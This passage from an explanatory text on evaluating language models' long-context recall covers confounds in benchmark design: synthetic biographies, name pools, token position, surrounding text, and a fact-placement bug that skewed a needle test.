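Random biographies also lose the natural associations between facts. A person who studied marine biology, for example, is more likely than average to work near the sea, and a reader can use such connections to tell people apart. LongBioBench draws the subject and the city independently, as Janik does with names and occupations. This prevents lucky guesses but removes associations that may help a model remember real documents. LongBioBench scores still seem relevant to practical tasks. Across 12 models, they had a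 correlation of 0.85 with scores on a benchmark of real-world tasks, though 12 models are too few for a precise estimate. Their correlation with scores on RULER, an older synthetic benchmark, was only 0.56.

Even a very large pool represents only names of the kind it contains. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had a pool of 25,825 common US names for a task in which two people are at work and one gives something to the other. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to name the recipient, whose name appears only once in the sentence, and was right 98% of the time. With that many names, the 15-point spread would leave an error of less than 0.1 points. But when Huang and colleagues substituted the names of ancient Chinese poets, accuracy fell to 83%.

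The names may not account for the whole drop. The original prompt ended with a phrase asking for the non-repeated name, and the new one ended only with "Answer:". In another condition, rewording the prompt while keeping the US names lowered accuracy to 71%, so wording also affects accuracy. Huang and colleagues deliberately selected changes that made the model less accurate. On the other hand, they discarded names that the tokenizer split into too many pieces, which removed nearly a third of the poets but only about 4% of the US names. The remaining poets may be easier for the model than the full set.

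Testing unfamiliar names is still worthwhile because it can reveal failures that no random sample from the usual pool would show. The test should change only the names and keep the prompt, scoring and token limit the same.

One compromise for a test like Janik's is to prepare ten pools of 20 names and run 15 shuffled lists from each. This takes the same 150 lists but covers 200 names, and comparing the pools shows how much the result depends on the choice of names. Most of the extra work is checking all 200 names for duplicates, variants, famous bearers and awkward tokens. Each name also gets only about 15 answers, which is enough to identify a name that the model always misses but too few to measure smaller differences.

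### Confounds outside the words

Neither shuffling words nor using new ones controls for other things that change with position. In a list of fixed length, for example, a fact's position determines its distance from the query. Varying the list length can separate the two. When Janik did this, accuracy on the first few facts hardly changed as more facts came between them and the query, which suggests that their advantage comes from being at the start of the list.

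In Moon and Lim's forward chains, a sentence's place in the text is also its place in the reasoning. The mixed chains separate the two. With 200 sentences, the models left out people from all parts of the text about equally often, but they were much more likely to leave out people from the middle of the reasoning. A researcher who tested only forward chains could easily have mistaken this for a weakness in the middle of the text.

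The surrounding text also affects how hard a fact is to retrieve. Yang and colleagues hid the same biographies among other biographies and in Paul Graham's essays. Retrieval was easier in the essays, by 7.9% for a single fact and by as much as 88.9% on the hardest retrieval task, probably because a biography stands out in an essay. Prompt wording can also have a large effect. Fitch found that the size of a position effect varied about fivefold between conditions.

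Changing even the number of facts to recall can unintentionally change something else about the test. *Inference for Reasoning Models* describes a needle test that hid either four or eight facts in a long text and counted an answer as correct only if it included all of them. The success rate was 25% with four facts and 85% with eight. If the facts were independent, the model would have found each one about 71% of the time with four facts and 98% with eight, although adding facts should not make each one easier to find.

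The error came from the program that placed the facts. With eight facts, it put more of them near the end of the text, where the model found them more easily. Changing the names or running more lists would not have fixed the error. The book's author, Luv Verma, discarded the result and wrote a new test with fixed positions and exact scoring. Qwen3-8B then found all four facts in all 30 trials at each length reported, up to 28,000 tokens.

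Verma noticed the mistake because the result made no sense. If the program had instead moved the extra facts towards the middle, the success rate would probably have fallen as the number of facts rose. Most people would expect that, so the mistake could easily have gone unnoticed.
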